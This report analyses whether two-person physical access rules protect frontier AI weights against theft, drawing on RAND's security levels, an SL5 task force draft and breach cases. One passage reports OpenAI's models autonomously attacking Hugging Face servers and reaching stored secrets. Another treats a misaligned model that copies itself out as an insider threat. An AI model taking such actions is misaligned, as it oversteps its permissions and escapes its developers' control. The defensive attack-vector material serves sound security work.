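# Do Two-Person Physical Access Rules Protect Frontier AI Model Weights?

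## Weights, two-person rules and the attackers considered

A two-person rule forbids anyone to handle something dangerous or valuable alone. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons. Some AI security proposals would also apply them to the machines that hold the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the weights are, how a thief would get them, and which thieves the rule is meant to stop.

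### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers inside an AI model that training sets. A developer starts with more or less random values, runs data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at each step. The finished weights encode everything the model can do. RAND, a US research organization, supplied most of this field's vocabulary in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It chose to study weights because they combine all of a model's expensive inputs, which are computing power, data and algorithmic work. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run a stolen model, someone who had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which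 the numbers fit. An expert might infer the architecture from the weight file itself.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen research ideas differ from stolen weights. A new training method is useful only to a rival who has the chips, data and engineers to build a model with it. Anyone who has a weight file can immediately run the model, and can retrain it for other purposes, without doing any research.

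A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. It can then change passwords and close the security gap, but the copy runs on someone else's computers, where the developer cannot ban accounts or monitor use. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, made the same point about monitoring models whose developers release the weights on purpose. One of its examples is Mistral AI, a French company that published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. A thief could do the same with a stolen model after removing its safeguards, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises. Newer models will overtake the stolen one, but it will not become less capable than it was when it was stolen.

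The size of the file also matters because it affects how a thief can carry it. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier weights took up terabytes, based on an outside estimate for GPT-4, and expected them to grow. The leading closed developers don't usually publish the size of their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief could halve that by compressing each number to one byte, usually with a small loss of quality.

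*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit industry task force, proposes a hardware limit on how much data can leave the systems holding the weights in a given time. The limit relies on the time it takes to transfer large files. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and about six months at one megabit per second. The draft adds that the limit works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the same boundary for legitimate work. The limit also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and a two-terabyte drive can fit in a pocket.

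### Two people in the room, or two approvals

Under a two-person presence rule, nobody may be in a protected area, or touch protected equipment, without a second authorized person there. The protected area can be any room, locked cage or building zone containing equipment that stores or processes the weights.

Multi-party authorization works inside the computer system. For example, when an engineer asks to export a set of weights, the software holds the request until a second authorized person approves it. Some designs instead split a cryptographic key among several people, so that the data stay unreadable until enough of them act together. Neither arrangement requires the people involved to be in the same building.

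A two-person presence rule and a two-person approval rule address different attacks. Suppose two technicians are standing beside a server that holds a model's weights when an attacker in another country logs in with an engineer's stolen password and starts copying them. The technicians are following the presence rule, but the server looks the same to them as it always does. Now suppose the server exports weights only after two approvals on a screen, and a technician working alone pulls out a drive. The approval rule has no effect because nobody has made a request. Whether the technician can read the weights depends on the drive's encryption and where the keys are.

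The names of these rules are easy to confuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalogue of security controls many American organizations follow, calls the rule about approvals "dual authorization" or "two-person control". Thiergart and colleagues, who build on the NIST catalogue and ask for both kinds of rule, call the physical one "two-person integrity". When a security policy uses one of these terms, it is worth checking whether it requires two people to be present or two people to approve an action.

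Both rules can fail if the two people collude, so NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty. It also asks them to consider the risk of requiring a second approval when public safety calls for an immediate response. The same concern applies to barring a lone person from a room during a fire or a coolant leak. Inattention is probably a more common problem. If the second approver clicks without reading, or the second technician spends the visit looking at a phone, the first person is effectively acting alone.

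### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

| No. | Attackers (OC) | Behind one operation | Defence of the same number (SL) |
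|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Can likely thwart them |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can likely thwart most |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less of all this but with access | Can likely thwart them |
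| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Can likely thwart most |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion, state resources | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

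The classes are cumulative, so an OC5 operation can do whatever an OC3 gang can do. The protection claimed for each security level also gets weaker towards the bottom of the table, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND based the levels on published evidence and interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nobody has tested the upper levels at a frontier developer, so they are best read as informed judgement about what ought to work.

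A lone insider is one person with legitimate access who acts against the organization without a partner inside it. RAND puts such people in OC3, alongside organized criminals. A disgruntled employee has nothing close to a million dollars or ten hackers, but RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either costs roughly the same. The defensive measures overlap only in part, so the SL3 benchmark combines both sets. RAND's feasibility score for an OC3 attack method therefore reflects whichever member of the class is best at it. For a method that needs access to the building, that may well be the employee rather than the criminals.

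The grouping can mislead in two other ways. First, RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who may have deep access through a laptop and never enter a data centre. A two-person access rule constrains only insiders who enter the room. Second, insiders can also be involved in attacks outside level three, since RAND lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among the methods open to an attacker. A technician alone with the server may be acting on a private grudge or working for a foreign service that has been preparing the operation for years.

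Developers seem to be close to SL3, the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that both companies are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below it. This small difference matters because SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

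### The public record of theft

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of none as of December 2025, and news outlets appear to have reported no confirmed case between then and early December 2026.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders tend to stay hidden for years. Decision-makers therefore have no base rate for estimating the benefit of a two-person rule.

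RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's language model LLaMA, which appeared on a file-sharing network in March 2023 while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. The second was a Mistral model, whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. On those accounts, the developers had already given copies to outsiders, so requiring a second person in the developer's own server room would have made no difference.

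In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model imitates some of the original's abilities, but the original's weights never leave the developer. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks because its analysis covers mimicry as well as theft. Distillation can be left out of a decision about guarding a room, because the copyist works through the same interface as a paying customer.

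A 2026 AI security incident also took place over the network. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced in July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own AI models had carried it out. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. The incident is not a confirmed weight theft, but it shows that an intruder can be software, which physical access rules cannot keep out. Thiergart and colleagues already class a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a form of insider threat that might try to copy itself out.

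### What would count in the rule's favour

A two-person presence rule helps against a particular theft only if some step requires a person at the equipment, that person would otherwise have been alone, and the companion would notice the theft and stop it or raise the alarm in time. A theft carried out remotely with a stolen password does not meet the first condition. A theft by a lone technician who removes a drive may meet all three, provided the companion knows what an authorized drive replacement looks like.

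The theft must also fail outright. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the same weights, and that extra spending against one does not make up for a gap in another. If a thief finds the room watched and takes the same file over the network a month later, the rule has only delayed the theft. For anyone deciding whether to adopt the rule, the question for each route is therefore which thefts would succeed without the rule and fail with it.

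## What the published proposals require

RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard both say that nobody should be alone with the machines that hold frontier weights. But they word the rule differently, which changes which rooms it covers, who counts as the second person and how many people a routine repair takes. At a lower security level, RAND also recommends a measure that resembles a two-person rule but isn't one.

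### RAND's physical requirements

RAND's physical requirements are modest at SL2, where an ordinary commercial cloud data centre is enough. At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints at all times. The developer must handle physical security itself or hire a high-end professional service, rather than leave it to the building's owner. Staff must also sweep the premises for intruders (RAND suggests hourly) and for unauthorized devices (monthly).

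None of this stops an authorized person, such as a technician with a valid badge, from working alone beside the servers, even though SL3 is the level RAND designed to stop insiders. Its main defences against them are background checks, short lists of people with access, and software that keeps even authorized users from reading the weights directly. RAND describes each benchmark as an estimate of the minimum for its level. By that estimate, a developer can likely thwart a lone insider without a presence rule.

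RAND's SL4 requirements restrict access to the "protected setup", which may be a single server or a whole data centre. Guards and electronic systems must watch every way in, so that "no single individual or pair of individuals" can reach the setup without further approval or validation. Staff must record every entry in a logbook and electronically. Nobody may take a laptop, phone or USB stick into or near the setup, and third parties may not enter.

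The SL4 requirement is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule in one respect. Two employees who have agreed to steal the weights together satisfy a two-person rule, because each accompanies the other, but under SL4 they would still need someone or something else to let them in. The wording would also cover a technician who has bribed a guard.

SL4 controls only entry. Someone who has obtained the further approval may work alone inside, which a rule requiring two people to be present would forbid. RAND also doesn't define "approval or validation". If a guard's glance at a badge counts, many guarded buildings may already comply. If a third person has to examine the reason for each visit, the requirement is much more demanding. A developer that adopts the SL4 wording should decide which it means.

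RAND's rule requiring other people to be present comes at SL5, under the label "supervised access for everyone". Nobody, however senior, may interact with the system unless other trusted and authorized staff are there too. A door guard would not necessarily count as one of those staff. SL5 also requires several armed guards at all times and frequent inspections of every device on the isolated network for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics. Because SL5 includes everything in SL4, the two people inside would also need approval or validation from outside the pair.

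The presence rule matters more at SL5 than it would at a lower level because SL5 also isolates the network. RAND allows outside connections to that network only where production depends on them, so all other work with the system has to be done in person. This shuts out many remote attackers, but it also brings more people into the room, and for more kinds of work. The presence rule is partly a response to that added risk. A developer whose engineers still log in remotely would be adopting the rule without the conditions RAND wrote it for.

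### The task force's Red Zones

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST's catalogue, which means that they reprint NIST's controls and add their own requirements to each. They put the presence rule under PE-2(3), a control that restricts who may enter a facility without an escort. NIST's own text lets an organization choose the criterion, such as a security clearance or a need for access, and doesn't mention a second person. The task force added that "two authorized individuals must be present at all times". A company that says it complies with NIST's PE-2(3) has therefore not necessarily adopted a two-person rule. (The draft separately requires two people's approval for certain commands inside the computer system.)

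The rule applies in Red Zones, which are hardened areas modelled on the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, all equipment is wired, and sensors detect movement inside. A Black Zone has no network path to the protected information, though it may be in the same building.

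Any system with network access to the protected information must be inside a Red Zone. Under the draft, a Red Zone can include offices in places such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links. A researcher at a terminal in such an office would be subject to the same two-person rule as a technician replacing a drive. The machines with direct access to the weights are in smaller "Weight Enclaves" within this network, but the rule applies to the whole Red Zone.

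Practical constraints probably explain why the draft allows for offices. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Thiergart also said US government clearances were too slow for the AI industry, which employs many people who are not US citizens. The draft replaces clearances with a private vetting scheme of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5.

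Under this scheme, a developer assigns every job a level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. At the top two levels, the developer also interviews employees and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Obligations also increase with level. People at SenL-3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited, and ask whether this level of security needs government help.

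Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, and the developer logs everything they do there. That may be manageable in a server hall with few visitors, but in an office full of researchers, the developer would have to vet most of them to SenL-5 or supply a great many escorts. Vetting most of them would be hard to reconcile with the view of some of RAND's experts, who insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens. The draft uses SenL-5, the custodian level, both for entering the room unescorted and for accessing the weights, although these are different permissions.

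Every Red Zone entrance and exit has a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors. People identify themselves there by more than one method, and sensors detect anyone who slips in behind them. This supports the two-person rule, because a developer can't be sure who is accompanying whom if strangers can follow staff through the door. However, the vestibule control does not require the doors to keep out someone who arrives alone. A developer would have to program the doors to do that or post a guard.

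The wording of PE-2(3) also leaves some practical matters open:

- **Empty rooms.** Read literally, "at all times" would mean keeping two people in the room around the clock. The draft's provisions for motion sensors and unoccupied rooms suggest that it means whenever anyone is inside.
- **Escorted visitors.** A vendor's technician and one escort make two people, but arguably only one of them is authorized. On a strict reading, the repair takes two custodians as well as the technician.
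- **Line of sight.** The control says that two people must be present, but not that they must be able to see each other. Two people at opposite ends of a large hall would seem to comply.

RAND's levels and the task force's draft give different answers to three basic questions about access:

| Requirement | May one authorized person work alone inside? | May two authorized people enter without further approval? | May an outside technician enter? |
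|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a restricted and logged visitor |
| RAND SL4 | Yes, after further approval or validation | No | No |
| RAND SL5 | No | No | No |
| Task force draft, PE-2(3) | No | Yes, if both are at SenL-5 | Yes, with an escort |

The last column may matter most in daily operation. A developer that relies on a chip maker's engineers for repairs could follow the task force's draft, but to meet RAND's SL4 it would have to train its own staff to do the work.

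### Other data centre proposals from 2026

NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239 (*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson 2026), contains no presence rule. It covers only the computing environment, including how people and programs gain access to it and how it computes, stores data and is managed. It leaves the site perimeter, the building and the personnel to a related initiative. If NIST ever recommends a presence rule for AI data centres, it will probably do so through that initiative.

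The omission therefore doesn't mean that NIST considered the rule and rejected it. Guo and Tomlinson treat insiders as a critical risk, and count autonomous AI agents among them. Their closest recommendation to a two-person rule is human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into production, but one person could give that approval from anywhere.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for running trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them through hardware that passes data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND's summary lists restricted physical access among the constraints but doesn't mention a two-person rule. Because the facilities are meant to reach SL5, a builder who followed RAND's 2024 benchmark would still have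 to supervise everyone's access.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a slide presentation on a similar kind of facility, instead proposes keeping as few people on site as possible. Its design uses fixed software, has no networking, and restricts what anyone may bring in. A developer could combine this with a two-person presence rule, since sending two people each time adds little work if staff seldom enter.

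That approach would be harder to apply in a large training centre. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Software can work around many of these failures until a scheduled visit, but someone eventually has to replace the parts. RAND recommends its design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, partly because the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use.

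### The evidence behind the requirements

RAND's requirements rest on the judgement of the experts it interviewed. It gives their number as 32 when describing its methods and as 31 in its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, and most of the others specialised in information security or AI. Only two were experts on insider threats, and RAND lists no separate group of physical security specialists. RAND looked for real cases in which each attack method in its report had worked. It compiled the defences by repeatedly consulting experts, and it reports no trial of supervised access.

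The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, where the most controversial measures were those they expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND doesn't say whether supervised access was one of them, but it would fit the description. The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in a benchmark than about which ones contribute most to security, so the presence rule's inclusion in SL5 doesn't show how much theft it would prevent. RAND says its benchmarks are not a standard and should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them.

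The task force's draft adds less independent support than it might seem to. It came out of nine months of workshops and research with people from AI developers, data centre companies and government, and it uses RAND's definition of SL5. The two groups of experts also overlap, as the acknowledgements in both documents include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. The agreement between the draft and RAND's report that nobody should be alone with the machines therefore partly reflects the views of the same community.

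A developer could gather better evidence itself. RAND already recommends penetration testing of physical security from SL3 upwards, in which hired testers try to get past the defences. The developer could have a tester pose as a technician and try to remove a drive, sometimes alone and sometimes with an unsuspecting companion. A few dozen attempts would show how often the companion notices, which none of these documents reports.

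There is little public evidence that any frontier developer has adopted a two-person presence rule. Neither the task force's draft nor *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, names a company that follows the rule. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft, but it states that being thanked does not imply endorsement. The task force aims to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it would not expect them to have reached it yet.

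In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Developers at that stage would not need a presence rule to meet RAND's benchmarks. They could still adopt one early, because sending two people instead of one requires no new technology.

Outsiders might not find out if a developer adopted a two-person rule. RAND advises developers at SL4 to treat the details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, so a company with such a rule might have good reason not to announce it. A public claim would also be hard to check. Under the task force's draft, a developer's own security chief or site security manager can certify its Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

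## Which routes to the weights pass through the guarded room

A presence rule can affect only thefts that bring somebody into the protected area. RAND's 2024 report helps show which thefts those are by listing 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. RAND found real attacks that had used the vast majority of these vectors.

An attack vector is usually one step in a theft. For example, a thief working remotely might trick an employee into giving up a password, use a software flaw to gain wider permissions, and then copy the weights to an outside server.

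### Sorting the 38 vectors

The answers below are an interpretation of RAND's categories, because RAND did not sort its list by whether someone has to be in the room.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Must a person be in the protected area? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | No |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | No |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | No |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | No |
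| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | No |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Sometimes, for example to plant a listening device |
| Unauthorized physical access to systems | 7 | Usually, but not for devices kept elsewhere |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | No |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Only if the recruited person uses physical access |

By this reading, 23 of the 38 vectors can be used without anyone in the protected area. They include password guessing, flaws in login software, forgotten copies of the weights on poorly protected machines, and tampering with third-party code that the developer downloads.

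Only seven vectors are physical, and a second person would do little about three of those. An attacker who targets devices elsewhere, such as a laptop in a hotel room, never enters the protected area. Two unarmed technicians could do little more than one to stop an armed break-in, and no more to stop a military takeover. That leaves four vectors: reaching the sensitive machines directly, planting portable devices, getting past the physical access controls, and breaking through the physical protection of the hardware. Some of these can also happen outside the room. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and someone could leave one on an engineer's desk.

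RAND calls this category "unauthorized" access. Doors, guards and alarms have to stop strangers, because a stranger who has got past the locks will not follow a staffing rule. The presence rule helps only indirectly. If staff always work in pairs, a person alone on a security camera is a reason to raise the alarm.

The rule mainly constrains people who are allowed in the room. RAND's list has no separate entry for these insiders, whom RAND treats as a threat that spans many of the categories. A technician with a valid badge who removes a drive would probably fall under direct physical access, although only the removal is unauthorized.

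Whether the remaining eight vectors pass through the guarded room depends on how the attacker carries them out. Three of them concern data or networks that are hard to reach. Someone may have to attach a wiretap inside the protected area, but a cable can also run through an unguarded part of the building. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its radio emissions or power use, and the sensor may be on the other side of a wall. To reach a network with no outside connection, an attacker may need someone to carry malicious software in on a storage device. If that person doesn't know what the device contains, a companion who also doesn't know is unlikely to object.

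The other five involve people. Bribery, extortion and planted job candidates all give the attacker an insider, who may never go near the hardware. A bribed engineer with permission to export weights can do it from a desk, while a bribed technician whose only access is to the racks has to enter the room, where the rule applies. RAND's last two entries are pressure on the organization itself and access that the organization has approved. If a company has agreed to let a visitor examine a machine, an escort may have instructions to allow it.

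### How feasible RAND's experts thought each route was

The number of vectors in a category does not measure how likely thieves are to use it. RAND could have split software flaws into ten vectors or merged them into one without changing how often thieves use them. A single physical route could matter more than a dozen remote ones if the developer had closed the remote ones.

RAND's feasibility scores are more informative. With its experts' help, RAND estimated the chance that each class of attacker, using each vector, would succeed in one operation against one target. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table below shows all seven physical vectors and six of the highest-scoring remote ones. It leaves out OC1 and OC2, the amateurs and opportunists, for whom no physical vector scores above 2.

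| Vector | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere | 3 | 4 | 5 |
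| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Remote** | | | |
| Flaws with a patch that the target hasn't installed | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' code and infrastructure | 4 | 5 | 5 |

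Nine of the 38 vectors score 5 for a standard state operation (OC4), and none of those nine requires anyone to be in the protected area. Some remote vectors score lower, such as secret backdoors in access control products, which score only 2 even for OC5.

Even so, the scores suggest that the room is not safe. For OC3, the class that includes insiders, RAND gave direct physical access a 3, or roughly an even chance of success. Bribery scores 4 for the same class, though RAND doesn't separate bribed technicians from bribed engineers. Planted job candidates score 1 for OC3 but 5 for OC5, so a state willing to wait could probably get someone hired.

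The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, unless the vector is about defeating a particular defence. Both remote and physical attacks should be harder at a frontier developer. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. An attacker who has tricked an employee out of a password may still be much further from the weights than one who has reached the server. Scores of 5 for social engineering and 3 for physical access therefore don't mean that remote theft is more likely in that proportion.

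The number of attempts also matters, because RAND's scores describe a single operation. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost and without sending anyone abroad. Someone who tries to enter a data centre risks arrest, and the developer will probably strengthen its defences after a failed attempt.

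RAND's experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital attacks, but their views on physical attacks, suppliers and human recruitment varied widely. The physical scores are therefore among the less certain ones, especially those for OC4 and OC5.

A developer that cuts its weights off from outside networks should expect a larger share of the remaining risk to come from physical access. RAND scored digital access to networks with no outside connection at 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, whereas ordinary remote attacks score 5 for OC4. Direct physical access scores 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. While the weights are on connected machines, most attackers have easier options than physical access.

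### Why the remote routes bypass the room

The remote routes that matter most here are through software flaws, stolen credentials, firmware and management controllers, and suppliers. In all four, the machine appears to be working normally, so a person beside it would see nothing wrong.

#### Software flaws

A server that answers customers' questions has to accept messages from outside. If the software that handles those messages has a flaw, an attacker may be able to send a message that makes the server run the attacker's instructions with the flawed program's permissions. Such a flaw can be especially serious in the program that runs the model, because that program has to be able to use the weights, or in software that controls it. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the weights in a more protected part of the system, but RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could protect a model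 that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers.

Software makers can't patch a flaw until they know about it. A flaw the maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It estimates that attackers first exploited flaws, on average, seven days before a patch was available. Installing every patch on the day it came out would not have prevented those early attacks.

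#### Stolen credentials

Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, prove a person's or program's identity to a computer. Many systems also issue a token after login so that the user does not have to log in again for every action. An attacker who steals a valid token may not need the password or the code sent to the employee's phone, and the computer grants the attacker the employee's permissions. If those permissions are not enough, the attacker can try to extend them, a step that RAND scored at 5 for OC3 and above.

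The presence rule doesn't help, since even an employee whose job requires a companion in the server room could lose a password at home.

#### Firmware and management controllers

Firmware is the software built into hardware such as a network card or a storage drive. It starts before the operating system and usually stays in place if staff reinstall that system. Administrators can often update firmware over the network, so they don't have to visit thousands of machines. An attacker who has gained administrator access or found a flaw in the update process can sometimes change it the same way, without entering the room.

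Most data centre servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. It lets staff do remotely much of what would otherwise require a visit, such as restarting the server, viewing its screen or reinstalling its software, even when the main system has crashed.

A developer can easily overlook this gap. Its policy might forbid anyone from using a server's keyboard or power button alone, while one administrator can still do the equivalent from home through the management controller. Kutscher recommends the strictest access limits for management platforms because they are among the most critical systems in an organization. A developer with a presence rule has another reason to set such limits, since these controllers provide a way around the rule.

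#### Suppliers

A developer buys its chips, servers and cooling systems from other companies, and builds its software partly from code that outsiders write. An attacker who compromises one of those suppliers can send tampered hardware or code through a channel the developer trusts. Two technicians may install a tampered part together while following every instruction correctly. A second person could notice a broken seal or the wrong serial number, but would not see a change inside a chip or in a signed software update.

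Suppliers may also hold information that an attacker wants, or have permission to connect to the developer's systems. An attacker who goes through a supplier may never need to breach the developer's own defences. The Mistral leak, which the company blamed on a customer's employee, happened in a similar way.

### Four cases and the missing second person

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, so the closest evidence comes from thefts of other AI secrets and break-ins at other kinds of company. The question in each of the four cases below is whether a second person in the server room would have changed the result.

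#### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains AI models. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Ding copied confidential material into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. They alleged that Google's software for detecting data leaks missed the transfers. They also alleged that Ding was meanwhile in contact with one Chinese technology company about becoming its chief technology officer, and later founded another.

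The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages that a former Google engineer took between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The trade secrets did not include model weights.

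A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that the thefts would do so (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

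A second person in the data centre would not have stopped Ding, because he copied the files on a laptop. But the case is an imperfect guide to weight theft, because a few thousand pages are a far smaller file than frontier weights. An output limit might block an upload of the weights and still let Ding's documents through.

The case also shows that a record of physical presence can be false. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) quotes the indictment's account of Google's security footage, in which another employee scanned Ding's badge on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that Ding would appear to be at the office. Google checked the footage only after learning that Ding had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a company.

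That was an ordinary office entrance, but the same trick could defeat a two-person rule. If a door opens whenever two valid badges touch the reader, one employee with a colleague's badge counts as two people. A developer needs a guard, a camera check or some other way to confirm that both badge holders are there.

#### Calls to the help desk

Kutscher describes how criminal groups like the one Mandiant tracks as UNC3944 persuade company help desk staff to help them get around login protections. The attackers can then enter the company's online services as if they were employees.

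Some intruders go further and take over the software that manages virtual machines, which are simulated computers, many of which can run on one physical server. Security tools inside a virtual machine may not detect an attacker who controls this software. Ransomware gangs have used that control to lock or disable many machines at once. Someone trying to steal weights could use it to reach the stored data, depending on the encryption.

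A second person in the server room would not have heard the phone call, but one at the help desk might have helped, for instance by calling the employee back before anyone reset a login.

#### A backdoor on network equipment

Mandiant has found a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances, the devices that connect an organization's systems to each other and to the outside. A backdoor gives an attacker a hidden way to get back into a system. Spies favour network appliances because these devices usually can't run the security software that companies install on laptops and servers. From an appliance, an intruder can read passwords and other data passing through the network.

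Kutscher reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed undetected for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the backdoor, they may have lost the evidence of how it got there. BRICKSTORM often survives a restart and the usual clean-up.

Technicians working in pairs could have walked past the affected equipment throughout those 400 days without noticing the intrusion. Keeping logs longer and monitoring the appliances would have given the victims a better chance of catching the intruders.

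#### Keys stolen from software vendors

Mandiant also investigated attacks in which thieves broke into companies that provide online software to other businesses. The thieves took the digital keys these companies held to their customers' systems, then used them to enter those systems and steal data on a large scale.

Posting two guards beside every server the customer owned would not have affected this attack. The attackers stole the keys at another company and later connected using keys the customer had approved.

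These four cases show that remote routes work, even against companies with large security budgets, but not that physical theft is rare. Three come from a firm whose clients call it about computer intrusions, and a technician who quietly copies a drive might leave no sign that would prompt such a call.

### What breach statistics add

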